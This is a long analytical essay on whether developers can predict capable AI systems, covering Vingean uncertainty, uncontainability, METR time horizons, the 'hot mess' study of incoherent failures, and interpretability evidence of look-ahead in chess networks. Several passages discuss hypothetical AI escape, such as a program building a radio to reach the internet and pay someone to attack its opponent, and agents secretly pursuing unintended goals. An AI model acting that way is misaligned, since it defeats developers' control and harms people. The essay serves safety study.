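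A made-up position shows how this is possible. The machine can play a quiet move, which gives it a 60% chance of winning, or sacrifice its queen. The observer cannot work out whether the sacrifice is sound, and gives it a 5% chance of winning by force and a 95% chance of losing. Deep Blue can work it out, and will sacrifice only if the sacrifice wins. Suppose the same third player finishes the game for either machine, so that the comparison is limited to this one move.

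| The observer's estimate | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| It plays the quiet move | 95% | 95% |
| It sacrifices the queen | 5% | 5% |
| It wins, judged before the move | 62% | 57.25% |
| It wins, after the quiet move | 60% | 60% |
| It wins, after the sacrifice | 100% | 5% |

Deep Blue wins 62% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 1) because it sacrifices only when the sacrifice works. RandomBlue also sacrifices 5% of the time, but without regard to whether the sacrifice works, so it wins 57.25% of the time (0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.05). The observer whose guesses RandomBlue uses would do better, because he would choose the quiet move and win 60% of the time.

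A queen sacrifice by Deep Blue is very bad news for its opponent, but the same sacrifice by RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random, is good news. Arbital writes EU[x] for Deep Blue's estimate of its chance of winning after move x. If Deep Blue plays z, the opponent learns that EU[z] > EU[y] for every other move y. If the opponent had thought z was a poor move, the most likely explanation is that Deep Blue found an advantage in it that the opponent missed. If RandomBlue plays z, the opponent learns nothing about whether z is a good move.

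Now suppose there are eight possible sacrifices, each with a 5% chance of winning by force, and at most one of them works. The observer gives Deep Blue a 60% chance of playing the quiet move and a 40% chance of playing a sacrifice. Deep Blue's winning chance rises to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1, or 76%, while RandomBlue's falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 38%. The observer's best guess at Deep Blue's move is now right 60% of the time instead of 95%, yet he is more confident that Deep Blue will win, a combination called Vingean uncertainty.

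The gap between the two players exists only because the observer cannot do the calculation. If he could, he would put either 0% or 100% on each sacrifice, and RandomBlue would play exactly like Deep Blue. At the other extreme, an observer who knew nothing about chess could assign 5% to each of 20 legal moves. Arbital points out that these probabilities would be well calibrated, because exactly one of the 20 moves gets played. But a RandomBlue built from them would play no better than Shannon's random player.

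Commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* asked whether only intelligence lets people predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. One wrote that nobody can calculate a pinball's path off the bumpers, but everyone knows it will end up in the hole. Another replied that someone who knows the odds at each bounce can work out where the ball will end up. Knowing the odds on each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to predict how his game will end, because the odds would be the same for a player who picked moves at random with those probabilities.

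The owner of a thermostat can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will switch on. This is a good objection to treating it as a mark of intelligence when we can predict a system's results but not its actions. But the owner could easily work out what the thermostat will do if they knew the weather and the number of guests, whereas Deep Blue's opponent can see the whole board and still can't predict its next move.

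### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the argument as a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even when we know its final goals. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
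3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The argument that anyone who can predict a system's choices could make equally good ones ignores time and tools. Someone who spent 720 years working through the search behind one of Deep Blue's moves would predict that move, but still couldn't find such moves in three minutes. Someone who ran a copy of Deep Blue would also predict the move, but would be no better at chess without the copy. Arbital allows for this by limiting the claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader of its page on the principle asked whether Deep Blue is smarter than us at all, since we could carry out every line of its program by hand, only more slowly. The answer depends on whether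 intelligence includes speed, and it should for a developer who has to decide today whether to run a system.

The third step is true only if the person can match every one of the agent's decisions. An agent may be cleverer overall without being cleverer in every choice. A person who isn't brilliant can still predict that a brilliant friend will take the last train home, because it is the only one left. The definition in step four has the same problem, since "smarter than any person" need not mean smarter at everything. It also compares the system with a single person, whereas developers work in teams and use computers.

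The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds. A person who cannot predict every decision might fail to predict one in a million or nearly all of them, and the proof does not establish which. Yampolskiy himself says that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and predicted. The example of Kasparov and Mr. G counts against this. A beginner who considers 30 moves equally likely gets log<sub>2</sub> 30, or about 4.9, bits of information from seeing any one of them, whether Kasparov or Mr. G played it. Kasparov is much further above the beginner than Mr. G is, but this changes the beginner's forecast of the result, not the surprise at each move.

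As evidence, Yampolskiy points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system IBM Watson and the game-playing system AlphaZero did not know what their systems would decide on each turn. But Dennett said much the same about the weak chess programs of 1971, so these cases do not show whether the unpredictability comes from superior ability or from the amount of calculation needed to predict each decision.

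In a game that nobody knows how to play perfectly, people who play worse than a machine cannot predict all of its moves without help and as quickly as it makes them. Developers who build a machine that plays better than they do can no longer rely on their own sense of the game to predict its next move.

Yampolskiy goes further and concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This assumes that if we can't predict each of a system's actions, we can't guarantee anything about them. That assumption does not always hold. A chess program that tests each move for legality can be guaranteed to play only legal moves, even if nobody can predict which ones it will choose.

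### Can an agent predict itself?

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for a contest on the future of AI, try to supply the missing step. They accept that safety does not require developers to predict every output, only to know whether the results of running a system will fall within some acceptable set, such as those in which it never lies to its operators. They argue that developers cannot know even this with certainty for a highly intelligent system.

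The argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can be certain what its deliberation will conclude before it deliberates. Suppose a fairly simple procedure could predict with certainty whether a system's deliberation would lead it outside the acceptable set. A sufficiently intelligent system could run this procedure on itself and learn the result without deliberating. This would contradict the premise, so no such procedure can exist.

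They admit that the premise rests on intuition. They also suggest that developers might avoid the conclusion if the procedure is more complex than the system it checks, or if they can somehow prevent the system from using it, but they find neither possibility promising. More simply, the argument does not apply to properties that deliberation cannot affect, such as the legality of a chess program's moves. It applies only to behaviour that the developers have left for the system to decide, which may be most of a general-purpose agent's behaviour.

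The essay also concedes that its argument does not apply to merely probable predictions. People often make such predictions about themselves, for instance that they probably won't have ice cream for dinner. But the essay argues that with stakes this high, a probable prediction should come with a proven margin of error, and that no reliable method provides one for the systems likely to become generally intelligent.

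### How far partial accuracy goes

Suppose a forecaster sees each position as it arises and correctly predicts 90% of a machine's moves. In a typical game of 40 moves, the forecaster would get about 36 right. But if the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.9<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.5%. On average, the forecaster would get about nine moves right before the first mistake.

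| Accuracy per move | Chance of 40 correct in a row |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 98.3% | 50% |
| 99% | 67% |

If an agent takes 500 actions during a task, developers who can predict each action with 99% accuracy have less than a 1% chance of predicting them all.

These figures depend on the errors being independent, and real errors often aren't. A forecaster who understood the machine perfectly in nine games out of ten and not at all in the tenth would also average 90%, but would predict 90% of the games without a mistake.

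Moves also differ in how hard they are to predict. In *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes his statistical model of chess players' choices, which estimates the probability of a move from its value compared with the alternatives and from the player's rating. His main principle is that a player's agreement with a computer means much less when one move clearly stands out than when many are nearly equal. The same applies to a forecaster's record. If half of the 40 moves are obvious and the forecaster predicts all of those correctly, 90% accuracy overall means only 80% on the others.

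The misses, though few, may also be important. A forecaster weaker than the machine will tend to miss moves that rely on something the machine has found and he has not, and these moves often decide the game. Someone whose forecasts are 90% accurate could therefore play the moves he forecasts and still lose to the machine every time.

### Closed and rich domains

A person who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so even the most intelligent opponent can do no better than draw. The game has at most 3<sup>9</sup>, or 19,683, board arrangements, because each of the nine squares is empty or holds a cross or a nought. Chess has vastly more. A perfect tic-tac-toe player still cannot always predict the opponent's next move, because all nine opening moves lead to a draw with correct play and a perfect opponent may choose any of them. But no move will reveal an advantage that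 the player had overlooked.

In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable if its possible strategies do not all fit in our minds, so that we cannot say sharply what it can and cannot do. This depends on the domain. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a novice in its play on the board, but the novice knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over. The real world is a far richer domain than any board game, and Yudkowsky adds that every game takes place inside it. His imaginary tic-tac-toe program turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch the human player, a strategy that appears nowhere in the 19,683 arrangements of the board. A language-model agent doesn't need such a far-fetched escape, because its developers have already given it access to files, programs and perhaps an email account.

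He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable if it can use facts we don't know to form strategies we would not recognise as good even if we saw them. People in the 11th century would have understood a plan to cool a house by running river water over its surfaces. They would not have understood a sketch of an air conditioner, because they did not know the physics behind it. The endgame tablebases are different, because experts know all the rules and are baffled only by the consequences.

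It is debatable whether a given domain allows this, and Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's considerations on both sides. Human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and past ways of exploiting it often surprised people, so a capable agent would probably find more. People in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the relevant laws. On the other hand, chemists know the rules of chemistry precisely enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. This suggests judging each domain by how well people know its rules and how far they can trace the consequences, instead of asking whether an agent is uncontainable in general.

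A system can also be unpredictable without being more capable than its developers. Yudkowsky describes a program that is less competent than people overall but searches a part of a rich domain that they find hard to explore. He thinks most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description. Other systems surprise people by failing, as Sutton and Barto's maze agents did when they missed the shortcut.

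This complicates the lesson of RandomBlue. An observer who knows that Deep Blue plays superbly and is trying to win can infer that a strange move is probably a good one. When an agent is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, developers who see it do something strange may be unable to tell from that alone whether it has found a good strategy or made a mistake.

### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

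In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* records that 13 of them commented, Vinge replied, and an open email discussion followed. Several participants objected to the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a very strong claim, because it means that we cannot gain knowledge about a world with superintelligence, not just that we lack it. If it were true, he said, nobody would have a reason to try to steer events towards a good result. He thought we could predict some things with reasonable confidence, such as that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that competing agents would behave in some of the ways economists expect of rational actors. The first prediction relies on the idea that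 agents with very different goals would use some of the same means. Bostrom also thought we might predict much more by knowing a superintelligence's values, since it would have great power to make the world conform to them.

Michael Nielsen, a physicist, found it "ridiculous" to say that no useful predictions were possible. He thought forecasts might become much less reliable, but people could at least exclude some outcomes, starting with those that the laws of physics forbid. These exclusions are about as secure as predictions get, since they hold whatever the agent's abilities or goals. But they still leave many outcomes possible, such as an agent deleting a company's files.

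In the email discussion, Finney (1998) compared people with ants, which can predict some aspects of human behaviour although our mental life is far beyond them. The comparison is fair but not very comforting, because ants may be unable to predict the aspects that matter most to them.

In his replies, Vinge conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a human-level mind could understand higher levels at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible. A superhuman mind might, for instance, have a top level not much deeper than a person's, with extraordinarily good intuition beneath it. He was prepared to defend the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. That claim is compatible with nearly everything Bostrom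 and Nielsen said.

Bostrom's more detailed predictions depend on knowing what the superintelligence values. He expected it to have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example shows that developers who train a network cannot take this for granted. An observer who is wrong about the agent's goal will be wrong about the outcome as well as the route, and the agent's skill will make it reach that unexpected outcome more reliably.

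## Does a system that appears to act many steps ahead really plan?

Near the end of the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing to Kasparov. On its 44th move it put a rook on White's back row, Kasparov pushed a pawn, and the IBM team resigned. Murray Campbell explained the rook move to a radio reporter in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014). He said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but at the last second a bug made it switch to a random move, which was so bad that the team gave up at once.

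Campbell had already told the statistician Nate Silver about the bug for Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise*. The story became famous for its second half, in which Kasparov takes the move for very deep foresight and never recovers his confidence, but this part is much less certain. Finley (2012), in Wired, attributes to Campbell the claim that Kasparov saw "superior intelligence" in the move, while Andy Boyd of the University of Houston gives nearly the same words as Silver's own argument. When Foo asked Campbell about the effect on Kasparov, he called it his "theory" and said he didn't know whether it was true. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard, passing on Kasparov's answer, said the move had no influence on his later play. Campbell is a good witness to the bug because he helped build the machine, but the claim about its effect is a guess about what Kasparov was thinking.

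Some press accounts also confuse the rook move with a much better one. In game 2, Kasparov set a trap that computers usually fell for, but Deep Blue avoided it and played a strong, quiet move. Finley says the buggy move came at the end of game 1 or the beginning of game 2, depending on who tells the story. He then quotes a grandmaster's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" as if it described the buggy move. Deep Blue was not ahead at the end of game 1, so the grandmaster must have meant game 2. TIME seems to make the same mistake. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, IBM had fixed the bug by game 2.

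### Four ways to find the same move

A move that looks far-sighted can come from search, learned judgement, memory of a similar position, or luck. With learned judgement, a system can rate a position accurately without working out what happens next. One impressive move is little evidence of which of these produced it, but the cause affects what we should expect the system to do elsewhere.

| Source of the move | In an unfamiliar position | When run again | With more time to think |
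|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Still good, if the system has the right rules and goal | Usually the same move | Usually better |
| Learned judgement | Worse as positions look less like the training data | The same move | No change |
| Remembered pattern | Bad wherever the old move no longer works | The same move | No change |
| Chance | As bad as before | A different move | No change |

An experimenter could test for planning by slightly altering the position in which the system made its impressive move, for instance by shifting one pawn so that a winning sacrifice now loses. A system that searches deeply enough will find the refutation and play something else, while one that remembers the pattern will sacrifice anyway. A system that relies on learned judgement might do either, so the experimenter needs many such pairs of positions.

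Real systems also mix the four. Deep Blue searched, but its scoring formula summarised human judgement, and its searches didn't always repeat exactly.

A move that appears planned may come from search, learned judgement, remembered patterns or chance, and each is hard to predict for a different reason. Developers need computing power to predict the result of a search. To predict learned judgement in a new position, they need to know which features the network responds to, and to predict remembered patterns, they need to know what was in the training data. If the move is random, they can at best learn how often each move occurs.

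### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to play chess by learned judgement alone, with no search program. They described the work in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), first released as *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

The training data came from a program that does search. The researchers downloaded 10 million human games from the chess site Lichess, which gave them about 530 million positions. They then had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position, and recorded its estimate of the chance of winning after that move. They computed this chance from Stockfish's score in hundredths of a pawn, c, with the formula

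win % = 100 / (1 + e<sup>−0.00368208c</sup>).

An advantage of one pawn counts as a 59% chance of winning, and an advantage of five pawns as 86%. A single processor would have taken about 24 years to produce the 15.3 billion estimates.

In the two-ply example, the search found that move A was worth −5 and move B was worth 0. A trainer can record these values and adjust a network's weights until the network outputs something close to them when given the position and the move. The trained network then rates B above A without generating any of the opponent's replies. A network trained on one position could memorise the answer. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained had 270 million weights, or one for every 57 estimates in its training data, so it had to learn features of positions that tend to accompany good search results. They call this approach amortised planning, since the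 search is done once, before training, and every later move benefits from it.

The network estimates its chance of winning after each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, which require a sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the starting positions were in its training data, so it wasn't just recalling them. The network also played in a tournament against several engines, some with search and some without. The tournament ratings use the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other.

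| System | Searches while playing | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

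Search added 478 Elo points to AlphaZero's value network, the part of the engine that rates positions. It added 440 to the value network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas. Ruoss and colleagues' network was rated 412 points below the Stockfish setting used to train it, so under the usual Elo formula it would score about 8.5% against that setting.

The word "grandmaster" in the original title is based on another rating, the 2895 that the network earned in blitz games against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* points out that the higher rating comes from about 150 games against people who had chosen to challenge a bot, and that people tend to resign when they are badly behind. It adds that even 2900 on Lichess might only barely be grandmaster level. Miłosz,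 Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, because nobody has tested any of these networks at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. That seems right, although master-level play without search is still remarkable.

The network received the current board but not the earlier moves, so it could not detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers needed a workaround for this. They had also labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not favour mate in two over mate in ten.

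Whether a network that imitates a chess engine's search is planning depends partly on how planning is defined. The network compares legal moves by their expected results, but nobody programmed it to generate replies or sequences of moves. It could still do something similar internally, since researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's network. Either way, replacing the search with a network makes moves harder to check. Someone who doubts one of Stockfish's moves can play through the line it calculated, but the network gives only a number for each move.

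### Unfamiliar chess

In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tried roughly the experiment that the four sources call for. They trained a network of the same size on the same data to output Stockfish's best move directly, then tested it on chess variants that were not in its training data. These included Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns.

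The network played against five weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a related engine in Horde. In standard chess it came third of six, 115 rating points ahead of Stockfish's level 2. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start, it came fifth, 124 points behind level 2. It came last in Horde, though it won 107 of its 500 games. This gradual decline is roughly what one would expect from learned judgement. Shuffling the pieces should have hurt a system relying on remembered positions much more, and should have hardly affected a search program.

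The network's ability to follow the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions better than its strategy did. Nothing forced it to play legally, yet more than 99% of its moves in Chess960 were legal. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90% of its moves were legal, but it chose Stockfish's top move only 2% of the time. Developers who saw an agent follow the rules in a strange situation could easily overestimate how well it would choose among the actions open to it.

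The shuffle made no difference against the players on Lichess, who include both people and bots. The network's rating was about 1,550 to 1,570 in both games. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that people also rely on patterns and memorised openings, so the shuffle makes them play worse too. If so, playing against humans is a poor way to detect whether a system searches. Systems that search can also fail in unfamiliar situations. Ordinary Stockfish could not play Horde at all, because its goal is checkmate and White has no king to mate.

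Solving puzzles, even those with long forced wins, can also be misleading evidence of thinking ahead. Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network further and tested it without search. Of the versions in the study, one trained only on puzzles improved the most at solving them but lost about 260 rating points in actual play.

Imitating a search is an imperfect way to learn to play without one. Leela's network learns from how often the search visited each move, which is only a rough guide to the best move for a player that cannot search. The training games also come from a player that does search, so a network playing without search makes weaker moves and reaches positions that its training seldom covered. Developers could test the network thoroughly on positions from those games and still be surprised by what it does in the positions it reaches when playing alone.

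### What a time horizon measures

Language-model agents are completing longer tasks, and people often cite this as evidence that the agents plan further ahead. The figures usually come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

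METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in human working time, and not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A time horizon also doesn't measure how far ahead the agent looks. METR's example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system where each fix reveals new problems. Nobody could plan all the fixes in advance, and an agent can get through the task by repeatedly making a change, running the tests and reading the error.

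Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of making a mistake on each step of a 100-step task, and any mistake it doesn't repair makes the task fail. If the mistakes are independent and it repairs none of them, it finishes 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or 0.6%, of the time. If it notices and repairs 95% of them, the chance of an unrepaired mistake falls to 0.25% per step, and it finishes 78% of the time. Its time horizon would be much longer, although it looks no further ahead than before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

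The horizons are now reaching the limit of what METR can reliably measure. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR also checks the runs for cheating, which can distort the results.

The agents may still plan. Some of the tasks probably require it, and the agents often write plans down. But an agent that works by correcting its errors is hard to predict even without a long plan, because what it does at step 60 depends on which error it ran into at step 59, and neither the developers nor the agent know in advance which error that will be.

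METR also describes how an agent based on GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. After trying each task a few times, a developer could predict the result for most of them, but could only estimate the probability of success for the others.

### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

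Hubinger and colleagues worried that a trained system might skilfully pursue an objective its developers did not intend, like the agent that goes to red things instead of doors. The system's failures would then follow a pattern. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) investigated whether capable models instead fail because they are a "hot mess" whose mistakes serve no goal.

They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

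error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

For programming tasks, the researchers scored which tests the model's code passed. If the code passes a single test with probability p, the error is 1 − p, the bias² is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which here equals p. A model that passes half the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 50%, and one that passes 90% of the time has 90%, even though it is more dependable.

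The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind the best models of 2026. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, errors became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took. Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

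As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became more consistent, but their errors on the hardest questions stayed just as inconsistent or became slightly more so. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, as if they learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

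Critics on the discussion site LessWrong objected to nearly every step. RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* argues that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most of the experiments, and that the measure has little to do with the usual meaning of incoherence. By that measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a far smaller squared bias would count as almost perfectly incoherent, even though it would hardly ever fail. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning can plausibly justify more of the possible answers than a short one, which would be a fact about the questions, not the models. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding about length but argues that a single number combines at least three kinds of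 failure, with different causes and fixes.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied in the comments on RobertM's post. He apologised for the sloppy blog post that accompanied the paper, and the researchers made clear in the post that they were measuring only the share of error due to variance. He defended the paper itself, writing that size does not consistently reduce incoherence and that the effect of length is extremely robust. He also thought that a model whose rare errors are nearly all variance would be better, because its bad behaviour would not add up across many copies.

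Length does seem to be the stronger result, and the two sides disagree less about size than it seems. A more serious problem is that Hägele and colleagues studied how models fail when trying to do what was asked, using tasks that could hardly have revealed a wrong goal. An agent that secretly wanted something else would have no particular reason to give the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times. They acknowledge that the training objective was not meaningfully wrong for their tasks, and that where it is wrong, they expect bias to dominate as models improve.

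Developers need different methods to predict the two kinds of failure. If an agent consistently pursues the wrong goal, they learn nothing new by running it again on the same task. They need a situation in which the wrong goal and the intended one lead to different outcomes, and one such test may be enough. Once they know the goal, they can predict outcomes in situations they never tried.

An incoherent agent has no goal that would explain its failures. Developers can still test it repeatedly to learn roughly how often it fails, though not when it will fail. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of 1,000. Developers who test it 100 times have a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

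Deep Blue's rook move was this sort of failure, and its designers could fix it because they had written the code and could look for a bug. A trained network usually has no faulty line of code to correct. Hägele and colleagues did find that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. This works for exam questions, but they point out that it is impractical for an agent acting in the world, which often can't undo its first attempt and try again.

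## What have researchers found inside networks that plan?

Researchers can look inside a network like Ruoss and colleagues' to check whether it works out any of the opponent's replies before it rates a move, which they cannot tell from its games and puzzle scores. They can record every value the network computes and change any of them. They have done this most thoroughly for networks that play chess or the box-pushing game Sokoban, and more recently for language models that write rhyming couplets.

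### Reading a network and changing it

A puzzle from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two main methods. White's only winning move is to put a knight on g6, where a pawn has to take it. White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. A player who sees the checkmate coming will choose the knight move, but so might someone who has only seen many similar sacrifices. The researchers wanted to know which of these is closer to what happens inside Leela Chess Zero's network when it plays without its search program.

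The network has 15 layers, each of which works on the results of the one before. Each layer produces 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. If the choice of the knight move depends on the rook move, some of these activations should contain information about the rook move.

A probe tests whether the information is there. Researchers collect activations from thousands of positions, together with the right answer for each, such as the square where the player's next piece will land. They then fit a simple formula that turns the activations into a guess. A linear probe, the simplest kind, gives each possible answer k the score

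score<sub>k</sub> = w<sub>k</sub> · h + b<sub>k</sub>,

where h is the list of activations, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training sets the weights w<sub>k</sub> and the constant b<sub>k</sub>, and the probe guesses the answer with the highest score. The researchers test it on positions that they did not use for training.

A probe can succeed by working out the answer itself from a description of the board, even if the network hasn't worked it out. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights, or on the raw board, and see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present in the network. The network may not use that information, in which case changing it wouldn't change what the network does.

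To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. A common way of doing this is activation patching. In the knight puzzle, it works like this:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability it gives to the knight move.
2. Make a small change to the position (here on h6) that alters which move is best, run the network on the changed position, and save all its activations.
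3. Run the network on the original position again, but replace the activations of one square, after one layer, with the saved ones.
4. Let the network finish, and see how far the probability of the knight move has fallen.

In the early layers, the replacement does the most damage on h6, where the two positions differ. In the late layers, it does the most damage on g6, where the knight lands. But in the middle layers, it does the most damage on h4, where the rook lands on White's following move. One would expect this if the choice of the knight move depended on the later rook move.

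### Look-ahead in Leela

Without search, the network still reaches a rating above 2600 on Lichess. Jenner and colleagues tested it on selected puzzles rather than typical positions. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a best line at least three ply long. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded the puzzles that the full network got wrong, because they would not have known which line to look for inside it. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained.

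This selection favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The findings therefore apply to hard tactical positions that Leela gets right, and provide little evidence about the quiet positions that fill most of a game.

The pattern from the example held on average over these puzzles. The researchers measured each effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. Patching the third ply's landing square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88, enough to take a probability from 50% to 13%. They also patched the most sensitive of the 61 squares other than the changed square and the landing squares of the first and third plies. This lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to take a probability from 50% to about 37%.

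The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. For each position, a head computes a weight for every pair of squares that determines how much information passes from one to the other. Each head has 4,096 of these weights, and Leela has 360 heads, which makes about 1.5 million weights in all. The twelfth head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third ply to the landing square of the first, which the researchers describe as moving it "backward in time". When they set the weight between those two squares to zero, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. But in most puzzles, removing the single weight lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so this head cannot be the whole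 mechanism.

Other heads seem to trace where pieces can go. The researchers found 22 whose weights resembled knight moves, 27 that resembled bishop moves and 29 that resembled rook moves. If the third ply was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information away from the square where the rook would land. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles long enough for this test. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference. The network apparently uses these heads partly to work out what a piece could do after a future move.

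The third line of evidence is a probe that found the landing square of the third ply with 92% accuracy after layer 12. The third ply is the player's own next move, after one reply by the opponent, which the paper describes as "2 turns ahead". The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights. The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a single best line.

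Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer lines, including about 2,200 puzzles of seven ply. Probes could still find some information about the seventh ply, the player's fourth move counting the present one. Their accuracy there was low, though better than on a random network, and Cruz thought the seventh ply was near the limit of the look-ahead.

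How much a later move mattered depended heavily on the type of position. The fifth ply strongly affected Leela's first move in puzzles where each of the opponent's first two replies captured the piece that had just moved, but it had hardly any effect when it was itself a capture of the piece that had just moved. The head that Jenner and colleagues had singled out mattered more in lines ending in checkmate, while another head in the same layer was more active in lines that did not. Someone who had measured look-ahead in only one of these groups would have been wrong about the others.

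Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares alternatives, using 609 puzzles in which Leela gave roughly equal probabilities to two good first moves. Disturbing the landing square of the third ply in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. A planner that compared the two lines would behave like this.

Neither study found that the landing square of the opponent's reply had a large effect of its own. This is surprising because, in a minimax search, a move's value depends on the opponent's best reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter. Cruz's probes did find information about the replies, which the network may use in a way that patching doesn't detect.

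### The dispute over search

Critics of this work argue that Leela may just have learned patterns that span several moves. One might consist of a knight that can be sacrificed on g6, a pawn that must take it, and a rook that can reach h4. Patching h4 would disrupt this pattern even if the network never calculated any moves ahead. If Leela has only learned such patterns, its apparent look-ahead would not carry over to positions where none of them fits.

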